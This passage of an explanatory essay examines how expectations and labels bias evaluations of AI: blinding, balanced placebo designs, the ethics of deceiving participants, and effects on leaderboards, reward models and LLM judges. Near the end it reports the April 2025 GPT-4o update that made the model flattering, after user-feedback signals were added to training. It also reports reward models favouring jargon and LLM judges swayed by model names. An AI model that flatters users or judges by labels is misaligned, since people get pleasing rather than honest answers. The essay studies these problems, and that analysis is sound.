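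Removing one component of a chatbot, as some digital placebos do, is more practical than imitating the whole chatbot. For example, a study could disable the chatbot's memory of earlier sessions for half of the participants, though the result would apply only to memory. For a new model, the natural placebo is the old model, described to participants as the new one. If all participants believe they have the new model but only half do, a difference between the two groups' results is hard to attribute to expectations.

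A measured effect is always relative to the control used. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a reporting template that covers the population, the type of AI access, the size of the effect, the period and what the AI was compared with. When expectations are a concern, it would be sensible to add what each group was told.

### Active controls with matched expectations

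Many studies give the control group another activity instead of a sham treatment. This is better than giving it nothing, but *The Pervasive Problem With Placebos in Psychology* (Boot, Simons and colleagues, 2013) argues that the activity controls for the placebo effect only if both groups expect the same improvement. The paper found that almost no psychological studies had made sure of this.

In training studies, for example, action video games seemed to improve attention and perception more than slower games did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Placebo Effect Largely Ignored in Psychological Intervention Studies* describes two surveys, each of 200 people, about what people expect from these games. Participants watched a short video of either the action game *Unreal Tournament* or a common control game, *Tetris* or *The Sims*. They then saw the tests used in the training studies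 and said whether playing the game would improve their scores. People expected the action game to help more on the same tests where the training studies had found a larger benefit.

This match does not prove that expectation caused the benefit. An action game visibly exercises quick reactions to things at the edge of the screen, so ordinary people might correctly predict which tests it improves. Boot and colleagues claim only that researchers need to rule out expectation as the cause before they credit the game.

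The same method can also provide evidence against a placebo effect. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* (Stothart, Simons and colleagues, 2014) surveyed people about how much six months of either brisk walking or stretching and toning would improve three mental abilities. Walking had helped more in trials, but the respondents did not expect more from it, and on some measures they tended to favor stretching. Expectations are therefore unlikely to explain walking's advantage.

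A weakness of the survey is that it may have excluded the people most likely to expect a benefit. Stothart and colleagues recruited 657 people and analysed 171. They excluded, among others, anyone who had heard of the link between aerobic exercise and mental ability, though a real trial would not necessarily turn these people away. In a study of AI, a similar rule would exclude everyone who had read that chatbots are good at the task.

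Each person in the survey also read about only one kind of exercise. People who know that another group is getting a different treatment may compare the two and change their expectations. Expectations can also change during a long treatment, for instance if walkers lose weight and conclude that the programme is working.

Such a survey would take an afternoon for an AI study. Before comparing a specialised therapy chatbot with a general one, researchers could show each to people outside the study and ask how much it would help with depression, anxiety and sleep. They need to ask about each outcome separately, because people may expect the two chatbots to help equally with depression but not with sleep. If expectations differ, the researchers can change the chatbots' descriptions until expectations match. Using people outside the study avoids drawing the participants' attention to their own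 expectations.

### Crossing what people get with what they are told

The balanced placebo design varies the treatment independently of what participants are told about it. As *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* explains, half of the participants are told they are getting a drug and half that they are getting a placebo, but only half of each group is told the truth. In a study of AI, the two treatments could be a new model and an old one.

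| | Told "new model" | Told "old model" |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the new model | true | false |
| Gets the old model | false | true |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of the model, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the description. The design can also show whether the two effects are additive, which ordinary trials have to assume. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues used a larger version of this grid, crossing three models with three descriptions.

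Hammami, Al-Gaai and colleagues (*Interaction between drug and placebo effects*, 2010) used the design to study caffeine. They randomly assigned 180 adults to receive either 300 milligrams of caffeine, about three cups of coffee, or a placebo. Each person took the same capsules twice, 48 hours apart, once from a bottle labelled "caffeine" and once from one labelled "placebo". For four hours after each dose, participants rated their energy from 0 to 100 and staff measured their blood pressure. The table converts the published results into average changes over the four hours.

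| Effect | Energy (points) | Systolic blood pressure (mm Hg) |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine, when people believed it was placebo | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| The word "caffeine", on placebo capsules | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| The word "caffeine", on caffeine capsules | 2.1 | about 0 |
| Caffeine and the word together | 7.4 | 7.5 |

The label raised people's reported energy almost as much as caffeine did, but it had no detectable effect on their blood pressure. The separate effects of caffeine and the label on energy add up to 9.4 points, while their combined effect was 7.4. Hammami and colleagues conclude that the two effects are less than additive. That would make sense, since someone who already feels energetic has less room to feel more so, but their data do not establish it. The label's effect was 2.1 points smaller when people took caffeine than when they took placebo, and a rough calculation from the published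 intervals gives this difference a 95% confidence interval of about −2.4 to 6.5, which includes zero.

If such an interaction is real, even a comparison with perfectly matched expectations can mislead. Caffeine added 5.2 points of energy among people who believed they had taken a placebo, but only 2.8 among people who believed they had taken caffeine. Similarly, a trial of an AI assistant in which both groups are enthusiastic could understate how much the assistant would help a sceptic. *Drug\*placebo interaction effect may bias clinical trials interpretation* describes an extension of the design that uses an antihistamine instead of caffeine and adds a group that takes both the drug and the placebo without being told which is which, as in an ordinary blinded trial. For chatbots, the equivalent would be a group that uses both models with the names hidden.

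The design works only if participants believe what they are told. Enck and colleagues warn that sceptical participants may wonder why anyone is telling them what they have received, so researchers need a plausible reason. Naming the model is normal with chatbots, since most products display it. But participants can test a chatbot in a way they can't test a capsule. If they are told that an obviously poor model is the latest flagship, a few hard questions can reveal that it isn't. False descriptions therefore have to be close enough to the truth that participants still believe them after using the model, which limits the range of expectations researchers can test.

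Enck and colleagues also describe a "half" version, in which everyone gets a placebo and half are told that it is the drug. This version is cheaper and common in placebo research, and a sham-AI experiment with two descriptions has the same form. But it cannot show how the description would affect ratings of a working system, where the effect might be different. In the caffeine trial, the label seemed to matter less when the capsule contained caffeine.

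### When participants guess

Blinding can fail even if nobody breaks the rules, because patients may recognise a drug by its side effects. Enck and colleagues point out that this would increase the placebo effect in the drug group and reduce it in the placebo group, making the drug look better than it is. Some trials therefore use an active placebo, which imitates the side effects but not the benefit. When comparing chatbots, researchers can equalise the delay, length and layout of replies. This removes clues about which chatbot wrote a reply, but it may also remove part of what makes one chatbot better, since a well-organised answer is easier to use.

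Researchers usually check blinding by asking people which condition they think they were in. If blinding worked, people in both groups should guess "real" about equally often. In the caffeine trial, Hammami and colleagues asked the staff who collected the data. The staff guessed "caffeine" for 51% to 52% of the people who received it and for 41% to 44% of those who received placebo. The researchers considered the blinding successful.

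Participants may correctly guess which system they used only because the real one helped them. Suppose that 100 people solve problems with a real AI tutor and 100 with an indistinguishable sham. Everyone who solves at least eight problems guesses that the tutor was real, and everyone else guesses that it was a sham. If 75 people in the real group and 45 in the sham group solve at least eight, the share guessing "real" differs by 30 percentage points, even though participants based their guesses only on how many problems they solved.

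Trying to repair this study by excluding everyone who guessed correctly would be a serious mistake, because the tutor would then appear to do harm. The exclusion would remove the 75 best performers from the real-tutor group and the 55 worst from the sham group. The 25 people left with the real tutor would all have solved fewer than eight problems, while the 45 left with the sham would all have solved at least eight.

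Researchers can ask participants to guess their condition early, before the AI could have benefited them. Anyone who guesses correctly at that point must be relying on something else. Researchers can also ask for the reasons behind a guess. "It answered instantly" suggests a flaw in the sham, while "I got more right than usual" suggests a benefit. However, an early question may start people looking for clues, and people do not always know why they believe something. Holman is more optimistic in *Why Most Sugar Pills Are Not Placebos*, using an antidepressant trial to argue that careful statistical analysis can identify what unblinded the patients.

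### What missing blinding does in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to measure how much bias a lack of blinding causes. They usually take many reviews of treatments, compare the blinded and unblinded trials within each review, and report a ratio of odds ratios, which is the odds ratio from the unblinded trials divided by the one from the blinded trials. An odds ratio below 1 means that a treatment reduces the odds of a bad outcome, so a ratio of odds ratios below 1 means that the unblinded trials found a larger benefit. For example, if blinded trials of a painkiller give an odds ratio of 0.70 and the ratio of odds ratios is 0.91, unblinded trials would give an odds ratio of about 0.64.

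The most careful study of this kind is MetaBLIND, which Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) reported in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. It covers 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and distinguishes between blinding patients, carers and observers. It found no evidence that blinding any of these groups changed estimated treatment effects on average. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies of the question and found modest exaggeration of results in some situations.

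| Who was not blinded | Source | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients, for outcomes they report | Moustgaard and colleagues | 0.91 | 0.61 to 1.34 |
| Observers, for subjective outcomes | Moustgaard and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Patients | Pitre and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Observers | Pitre and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.71 to 0.96 |
| Observers, compared within the same trials | Pitre and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.92 |

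MetaBLIND's result for patient-reported outcomes is the most relevant to AI ratings, but also the least precise. Converted to standard deviations in the usual way, its interval runs from exaggerating the treatment effect by about 0.27 to understating it by about 0.16. The average placebo effect on patient-reported outcomes in the review by Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche was 0.26 standard deviations, so MetaBLIND's result is compatible both with no bias and with a bias as large as the whole placebo effect.

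Comparisons between trials are also difficult because trials that use blinding tend to be better in other ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded observers had three times the odds of properly concealing which treatment the next patient would get. Such differences should make a lack of blinding look more harmful than it is, as Moustgaard and colleagues note, so the differences do not easily explain a null result. Misclassification could explain one, because a trial counts as blinded based on its procedure, even if most of its patients guessed their treatment. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend repeating the study and continuing to blind trials in the meantime.

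When blinded and unblinded observers assess outcomes in the same trial, differences in quality between trials can't explain why their assessments differ. The studies that Pitre and colleagues pooled for the last row of the table made this comparison, and the unblinded observers saw more benefit. In one study, the estimated exaggeration was 0.2 standard deviations for subjective outcomes scored on a scale. These within-trial comparisons are the strongest evidence of bias, and they apply directly to experts who grade work done with and without AI.

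To measure the bias that comes from not blinding patients, a trial can randomise some patients to a blinded part and others to an unblinded part. Hróbjartsson, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2014), in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials*, reviewed trials that did this and found pronounced bias in patient-reported outcomes, mainly in complementary medicine. They also found that unblinded control patients were 1.79 times as likely to drop out as blinded ones, and perhaps 1.55 times as likely to get other treatment. In an AI study, people who know they are in the control group may also look for help elsewhere, most obviously from another chatbot.

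Results from particular fields vary. In dental research, *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* found that effects were 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials where neither patients nor assessors were blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.68 for side effects where participants were not blinded, meaning that the unblinded trials reported less harm. If patients who knew they were taking a drug had imagined side effects, one would expect those trials to report more harm. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, a survey of this research, supports the view that a lack of blinding exaggerates benefits.

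These figures suggest that blinding graders is worth the small effort it takes. But they can't simply be subtracted from the result of an unblinded AI study, because they are averages over very different treatments, and MetaBLIND did not find more bias where outcomes were more subjective.

### Measuring expectations and adjusting for them

Researchers who cannot equalise expectations can at least measure them, which von Felten and colleagues recommend as an alternative to placebo and active controls. Asking participants what they expect before use shows whether the groups started with different expectations, and asking again afterwards shows whether their expectations diverged during use.

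Researchers can try to remove the effect of expectation statistically by comparing people in the two groups who reported the same expectation, but this can fail because questionnaires measure expectations imperfectly. Suppose that two chatbots are equally good, that people expect two points more from the first, and that each point of expectation adds 0.4 to the rating. The first chatbot will appear 0.8 points better. If half of the variation in people's answers within each group is random error, the link between answers and ratings will be weaker, and the estimated effect of each point of reported expectation will be only 0.2. The adjustment will then subtract only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, so the first chatbot will still appear 0.4 points better. Readers may trust this figure more than the raw one because it is labeled "controlled for expectations".

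Adjusting for expectations can also remove a real effect. If researchers ask about expectations after ten minutes of use, the answers will partly reflect how good those ten minutes were. Suppose one chatbot is truly better by one point, and its users have therefore come to expect one point more. If each point of expectation goes with 0.6 points of rating, the adjusted difference will be only 0.4 points, because the adjustment removes 0.6 points as bias even though the users' higher expectations were accurate.

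Asking users about their expectations before they use the AI avoids this problem but misses expectations that form later. Researchers also don't assign the measured expectations at random, so adjusting for them may also adjust for skill at prompting. The measurements are more useful as a warning that the groups expected different things, in which case improving the study design is safer than improving the regression. If the groups had the same expectations, researchers can be more confident in the result.

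### Deceiving participants

Many of these designs involve lying. In an ordinary blinded trial, researchers truthfully tell people that they will receive either a drug or a placebo, but not which one. In a balanced placebo design, they tell half of the participants something false. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, reject the argument that this is no worse than any other use of placebos. The same distinction applies to AI, where hiding a model's name withholds information but calling GPT-3.5 "GPT-5" is a lie.

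The American Psychological Association's guidelines, as Miller and colleagues quote them, allow deception on three conditions. The study must be valuable enough to justify the deception, and there must be no workable way to do it without deceiving people. Researchers must not deceive people about anything likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. And they must explain the deception as soon as they can, preferably when each person finishes taking part, and let people withdraw their data.

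Miller and colleagues consider this insufficient because participants never choose whether to be in a deceptive study. Explaining the deception afterwards (debriefing) may repair some of the harm, but it does not restore that choice. They propose "authorised deception", in which researchers state in the consent form that they have deliberately misdescribed some aspects of the study, that an ethics committee has checked that the form is accurate about the main risks, and that they will explain everything at the end.

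Limited evidence suggests that such a warning does not spoil the experiment by making people suspicious. In one experiment, 68 psychology students judged responsibility in a rape case after reading a true or false account of the verdict. A warning that they might be purposely misinformed made no difference to their judgements, though Miller and colleagues point out that psychology students may expect to be deceived anyway. Enck and colleagues cite a laboratory study of placebo pain relief in which authorised deception did not distort the data either. If a warning put people off joining, Miller and colleagues would take that as a sign that those people do not want to be deceived, which hardly justifies deceiving them without a warning.

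Hammami and colleagues instead told participants that the study compared caffeine with placebo, but not that the labels might be false. After the study had ended and everyone had been paid, the researchers explained the deception and asked for consent again. All 95 people they could reach agreed, but they had recruited 180, so we don't know whether the other 85 would have agreed.

The risk of deceiving participants depends heavily on the study's topic. People will probably laugh when they learn that an "AI-assisted" mouse was an ordinary one. But if they confided in a chatbot about a bereavement, believing it was a person, they may feel humiliated when they learn the truth, or lose the comfort they took from the conversation. False labels on medical advice could also affect what people do about their health before researchers correct the labels.

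Debriefing therefore has to correct specific beliefs as well as reveal the deception. If a study described a real product as unreliable, participants should leave knowing which claims were invented. Miller and colleagues are particularly critical of doctors who deceive their own patients, because patients have reason to trust them. A company that tests false descriptions on its existing users is in a similar position, and a general clause about research in its terms of service does not amount to authorised deception.

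## Preference data used to train and rank models

Companies train chatbots on people's choices between replies, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by such choices. If a description can change how someone rates a chatbot, it might also change these choices, and through them the next model or the order of the ranking. Morabito and colleagues extend the results of their experiment with misdescribed models to leaderboards in this way. The argument needs four premises:

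1. The people who judge replies hold expectations about the systems that wrote them.
2. Those expectations change how people judge identical replies.
3. The expectations differ between the replies that people compare.
4. The reward model or leaderboard treats the resulting difference as a difference in quality.

The experiments described so far support the first two premises fairly well, at least where quality is hard to judge. Whether the other two hold depends on how a company or website collects its data.

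### Bradley–Terry with an expectation term

In the Bradley–Terry model, which converts a gap between two scores into a probability, expectation can enter as an extra term. Let *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> be the quality of the two replies, and let *b*<sub>A</sub> and *b*<sub>B</sub> be the boost that each reply gets from what the rater expects of its source. Then

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−[(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) + (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>)]</sup>)

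The total is measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means even odds. As with ratings, equal boosts to both sides of a comparison cancel out.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but raters' higher expectations of A give it a lead of 0.4 logits. A then wins 1 / (1 + e<sup>−0.4</sup>), or about 60%, of the comparisons. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One logit is therefore 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, and expectations alone put A about 70 points ahead.

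A gap of 0.4 logits is plausible. When Ovsyannikova and colleagues added true source labels, participants chose the AI's reply over a selected writer's 57% of the time, down from 68%, a change of 0.47 logits. But those labels distinguished humans from AI, and labels naming two rival chatbots may have less effect.

The gap also shrinks quickly if only some voters have different expectations of the two models.

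| Share of voters with a gap of 0.4 logits | A's win rate | A's lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.9% | 70 |
| Half | 54.9% | 34 |
| One in ten | 51.0% | 7 |

Researchers cannot separate quality from boost using votes alone, because the formula contains only their sum. A model with a quality of 1.0 and no boost wins exactly as often as one with a quality of 0.6 and a boost of 0.4. Collecting more votes only makes the estimate of the sum more precise. To separate the two, researchers have to change what people expect while keeping the replies the same.

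### Three ways of collecting preferences

The premises fare differently in the three main sources of preference data.

| Premise | Blind paid comparisons | Anonymous public votes | Thumbs up or down in a named product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters hold expectations | Yes, mostly about AI in general | Yes, probably also about particular models | Yes, about the product they are using |
| Expectations change judgements of identical replies | Likely if quality is hard to judge | Likely if quality is hard to judge | Likely if quality is hard to judge |
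| Expectations differ between the replies | Rarely | For voters who recognise or guess a model | Rarely within one version, possibly between versions |
| The score absorbs the difference | If it goes with something in the text | Yes, because each model has its own score | If it goes with something in the text |

A contractor who compares replies labelled only "reply 1" and "reply 2" may admire or distrust AI, but has no reason to expect more of one reply than of the other. The contractor's expectations therefore affect the ratings of both replies equally and don't bias the comparison. The same is true when both replies come from one model, even if the contractor recognises it.

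Arena, the public leaderboard, protects its rankings in much the same way. According to its *FAQ*, visitors see the models' names only after they vote, and votes cast after the names appear do not count. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare side by side, but the site keeps those votes for research and excludes them from the ranking. Morabito and colleagues' participants read a page about their model before they used it. A voter who does not know which model is answering cannot apply such a description to one of the replies, so the study's result does not carry over directly to an anonymous leaderboard.

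### When voters recognise a model

Hiding models' names does not always conceal their identity, because the text of a reply is often enough to identify the model that wrote it. A voter who recognises a model may be influenced by expectations about it, much as if its name had been shown.

Some voters may actively try to identify the models. Arena's April 2026 policy is to tell its community when it adds a public model for testing. Visitors who come to try the new model may guess that it wrote whichever reply looks unfamiliar. Regular users of one chatbot may recognize its style and vote for it, or against it if they have grown tired of it.

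Raters' guesses about which model wrote a response can bias rankings even when the guesses are wrong. Wrong guesses spread evenly across models only add noise, but people will probably mistake some models for a famous rival more often than others. A small company whose model writes like the market leader's could then benefit from the leader's reputation. Arena adjusts its rankings for some features of style, which might remove some of this effect, but only the part associated with those features.

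The effect of recognition on the rankings depends on how often voters recognise or guess a model and how much they then boost it. If they recognise or guess it in one vote in ten and the boost is 0.4 logits, the effect is about seven Elo points. This could reorder two closely matched models but would not lift a poor one to the top.

### When beliefs change the questions

Expectations can also distort a ranking when every vote is a fair judgement of the two replies. Voters write the prompt before seeing either reply, and what they ask depends on what they think AI can do. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of coding questions and 45% of ordinary conversations. If half the prompts are about coding, A wins 52.5% of the votes. If voters believe chatbots are bad at programming, and so only a fifth of their prompts are about coding, A wins 48% and falls behind B.

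In this case the boosts are equal, so the formula with the expectation term shows no bias. The ranking correctly shows which model wins on the questions people actually ask, but it is misleading as a measure of what the models can do. Separate rankings for different kinds of question solve much of the problem, but voters who doubt a model's ability may also ask easier questions within each category, and easy questions hide differences between models.

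Expectations can also affect the data in paid work if contractors write their own prompts. A contractor who has heard that a new model is much better at reasoning may give it harder problems. The training data will then contain more hard problems, which could be useful.

### What a reward model can absorb

A leaderboard gives each model a score, so anything that wins votes for that model raises its score. A reward model usually receives only a question and a reply, so it can learn an effect of expectation only if that effect correlates with something in the text.

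Suppose a company asks contractors to compare pairs of replies and puts a flattering label on one reply in each pair, chosen at random. Suppose also that the label raises the log-odds of a reply being chosen by 0.4. Without labels, a reply that is better by one logit should win 73.1% of the time. It wins 80.2% of the time when it has the label and 64.6% when the other reply does. The average is 72.4%, so a reward model trained on these comparisons will slightly underestimate the difference in quality but will still rank the better reply higher.

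If the label always appears on the new model's replies, that model's habits will predict which reply contractors prefer. These might include using more headings or opening by restating the question. The reward model will then score headings and restatements more highly, and the training algorithm will encourage them in the next chatbot, even though the contractors were responding to the label. The same happens when contractors recognise a model from its text, because the features they recognise are also available to the reward model.

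Reward models may exaggerate the style preferences they learn. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's when one reply had been altered to add a superficial feature, such as jargon or vagueness. The reward models chose the altered replies at systematically different rates from people, and preferred jargon and vague statements more strongly. The study did not vary anyone's expectations, so it is evidence only that reward models can amplify a small bias towards a style, not that expectations cause the bias.

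### Thumbs up in a named product

People who rate replies inside ChatGPT know that they are using ChatGPT. Their expectations therefore affect every reply, which matters less than it may seem. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up with probability

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r* + *b* − *c*)</sup>)

where *r* is the quality of the reply, *b* is the boost from the product's reputation and *c* is the standard the user applies. If *b* and *c* are the same for all replies, a good reputation increases the number of thumbs up but does not change which replies get the most.

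Users' expectations can bias preference data when a company pools ratings from model versions with different reputations. If calling one version "flagship" raises the log-odds of a thumbs up by 0.4, a reply that would otherwise get a thumbs up half of the time gets one about 60% of the time. A reward model trained on the pooled ratings may then learn to reward the flagship's style. The label could also lower ratings, because people who expect more of the flagship may judge it by a higher standard or give it harder work. Researchers would have to measure which effect is larger.

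The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, shows how user feedback enters training. OpenAI says it scores each response the model gives during training on several reward signals, including whether the response is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

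Changing the weight given to user feedback can change which reply ranks higher, even if the replies' scores stay the same. In a made-up example, an honest reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for a tenth of the total, the honest reply wins by 0.68 to 0.54. If it counts for four-tenths, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.62.

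User feedback also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI gives candidate models to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs up and down, their preferences between replies shown side by side, and how they use the model. The users' reactions and most of the company's own tests were favourable, but none of those tests specifically tracked sycophancy before release. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

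OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so excitement about a new model probably doesn't explain the favourable response. Hiding the version from users would not have prevented the problem either, since they liked the replies themselves. Blinding keeps a model's reputation from influencing preference data, but people can still prefer replies that aren't good for them.

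### How little evidence there is on model names

There is little direct evidence from experiments that show people pairs of replies, assign model names to the replies at random and count the votes. Such evidence would make the argument much stronger. Morabito and colleagues used real model names, but they combined the names with scores for speed and reasoning, and each participant rated only one model.

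Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, come closer to testing identical replies. In two experiments with a total sample of 1,260, they used priming statements to raise or lower expectations. Both people and language models scored suggestions of equivalent quality higher when expectations were higher. The distortion grew with the gap between a suggestion's expected and actual quality.

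The Bayesian model described earlier predicts this last result. If a judge expects *m*, has an impression *x* and gives the expectation a weight of *w*, the judgement differs from the impression by *w* · (*m* − *x*), which is proportional to the gap between expectation and impression. So the result is evidence that expectations change judgements, but it does not show that the judges were unreasonable. It also does not show what happens when judges compare two replies labelled with different model names, because a statement meant to raise expectations may influence judges much more than the word "Gemini" does.

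| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Descriptions change ratings of AI | Measured in people |
| "Human" and "AI" labels change choices between replies | Measured in people |
| Model names alone change people's choices between replies | Mostly inferred |
| Voters on anonymous leaderboards recognise models often enough to change the ranking | Inferred |
| Reward models learn expectation effects from real preference data | Inferred |

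The missing experiment would randomly assign Arena visitors to see the models' names or not. With two equally good models, about 400 votes with the names hidden and 400 with them visible would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.4 logits. Arena's existing anonymous and side-by-side votes allow a rough comparison, but visitors choose which models to compare side by side, and people who seek out a model may like it for good reasons.

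The site, then called LMArena, told its users that their preferences had already changed how companies train models and which models they release. If so, even an effect of ten or twenty points would be worth knowing about.

### Whether annotators have preferences at all

Evaluators who hide models' names from raters assume that the raters have stable opinions of the replies, which the names would distort. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that annotators do the same, especially when judging harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than the other.

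Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing sets of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases they selected, and are weak evidence about annotation in general.

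In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI were. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and a reworded version 0.

In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency systematically biases ratings towards leniency and does not average out.

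This conclusion is open to doubt. Part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from how annotators use the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything between 90 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by 15 points, however carelessly they rate, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can. Removing annotators also makes the panel smaller, which will reverse some close verdicts by chance, so it would help to know how many change when the same number of annotators are removed at random. The 13.2 points are the difference between two groups of annotators, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

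These were also ratings of requests, whereas a reward model usually learns from choices between replies. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering annotators in this way produces better reward models.

Their study did not test expectations, but it suggests where they would have the most influence. In the Bayesian model, a description gets more weight when a person's impression is noisier. A rater who would score the same reply 33 points apart on different days has a very noisy impression, so a label could easily determine the score.

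### The state of the rater

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators' working conditions can also affect their choices. Someone who has spent weeks labelling distressing material might start to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional support. They add the rater's state *s* to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred, given *s*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−[*r*(A, *s*) − *r*(B, *s*)]</sup>)

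The reward model learns from the average of these probabilities across all the annotators' states. If the states vary randomly around a neutral one, their effects act as noise and shrink as the data grows. But if most annotators are in a similar state for months, the average shifts, and more data will not correct it.

This holds even if the annotators never influence one another. Correlation between their ratings is a separate problem because it reduces the information in the data. By a standard formula, *n* ratings with a correlation of *ρ* contain about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.01, a thousand ratings are equivalent to about 91 independent ones.

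Expectation fits the same equation if *s* stands for what the annotator has heard about the models. A rumour that the company's next model is much warmer could shift all annotators' judgements in the same direction if they can tell which replies come from it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no data on the size of any such shift. They set out five testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They also note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from choosing between replies.

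### Steering annotators on purpose

The best evidence that the way companies ask for preferences can affect what a model learns comes from researchers who deliberately influenced people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its goal. Everyone learned these rules before choosing the better route in each pair.

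People following the rules could reasonably judge a route either by the points it collected (its partial return) or by how far its decisions fell short of the best available (its regret). A route that stops just before the goal may have collected few points even though every decision was right. An algorithm that assumes one standard will misinterpret the preferences of people who use the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of steering people towards a particular standard for judging routes. They showed the relevant numbers beside each route, trained people to calculate those numbers, or changed only the question they asked.

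| Intervention | People in each group | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 39 to 43 | Significant shift towards both standards |
| Train people, same task | 10 | Significant shift towards both standards |
| Train people, then switch to a new task | 10 | Significant shift for partial return only |
| Change the question | 9 | Small shift, significant for partial return only |

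In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The routes and scoring rules were the same, but the groups chose differently. Reward functions trained on the second group's choices usually produced near-optimal driving more often than those trained on the control group's. When people had been trained to judge by points collected, their choices fitted that standard better than the control group's but led to worse results.

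These experiments link changes in how people judge to changes in what an algorithm learns, a step that studies of labels leave out. However, the groups were small, and the interventions changed the standard people applied, not their expectations of a system. Routes on a grid also have correct scores, unlike most chatbot replies.

Steering annotators in this way is not necessarily a fault. A company that wants accurate answers should tell its annotators to check facts, which will also change their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people overrode their own judgement because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. Annotators' choices may therefore reflect beliefs about what the system should become, as when someone rejects a reply they like because they think an AI should be stricter than they are.

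### Whether model judges escape the problem

Companies increasingly use language models instead of people to compare replies. Fatigue does not affect these models' judgments, and they are not exposed to launch advertisements, although their training data may well include articles about the launch. Labels can also influence their judgments.

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people and eight language models to rate answers to health questions, labelled either "human" or "AI". All eight models rated the same answers as more trustworthy with the "human" label, and most of the differences were significant. People did the same, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five other models compared two summaries from the same language model, one labelled "LLM" and the other labelled as traditional machine learning. The labels shifted between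 29% and 51% of the models' decisions towards the summary that the label favoured.

The names of particular models also affect preference judgments. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models each write ten short blog posts and then choose the best post for each title. The table shows how often two of the judges chose their own posts.

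| Judge | No name | Its own name | A false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 11.3% | 51.4% (as "Claude") |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7% | 60.0% | 18.5% (as "Gemini") |

The name "Claude" helped and the name "Gemini" hurt, even when Gemini was the judge, so reputation explains the pattern better than a bias toward the judge's own name. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only ten titles, but the changes are large. Scores for separate qualities such as coherence changed by at most 12 percentage points. *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, a forum post about models that review work, similarly found that Qwen3.6-27B treated work labeled with Anthropic names best and work labeled with Qwen names worst.

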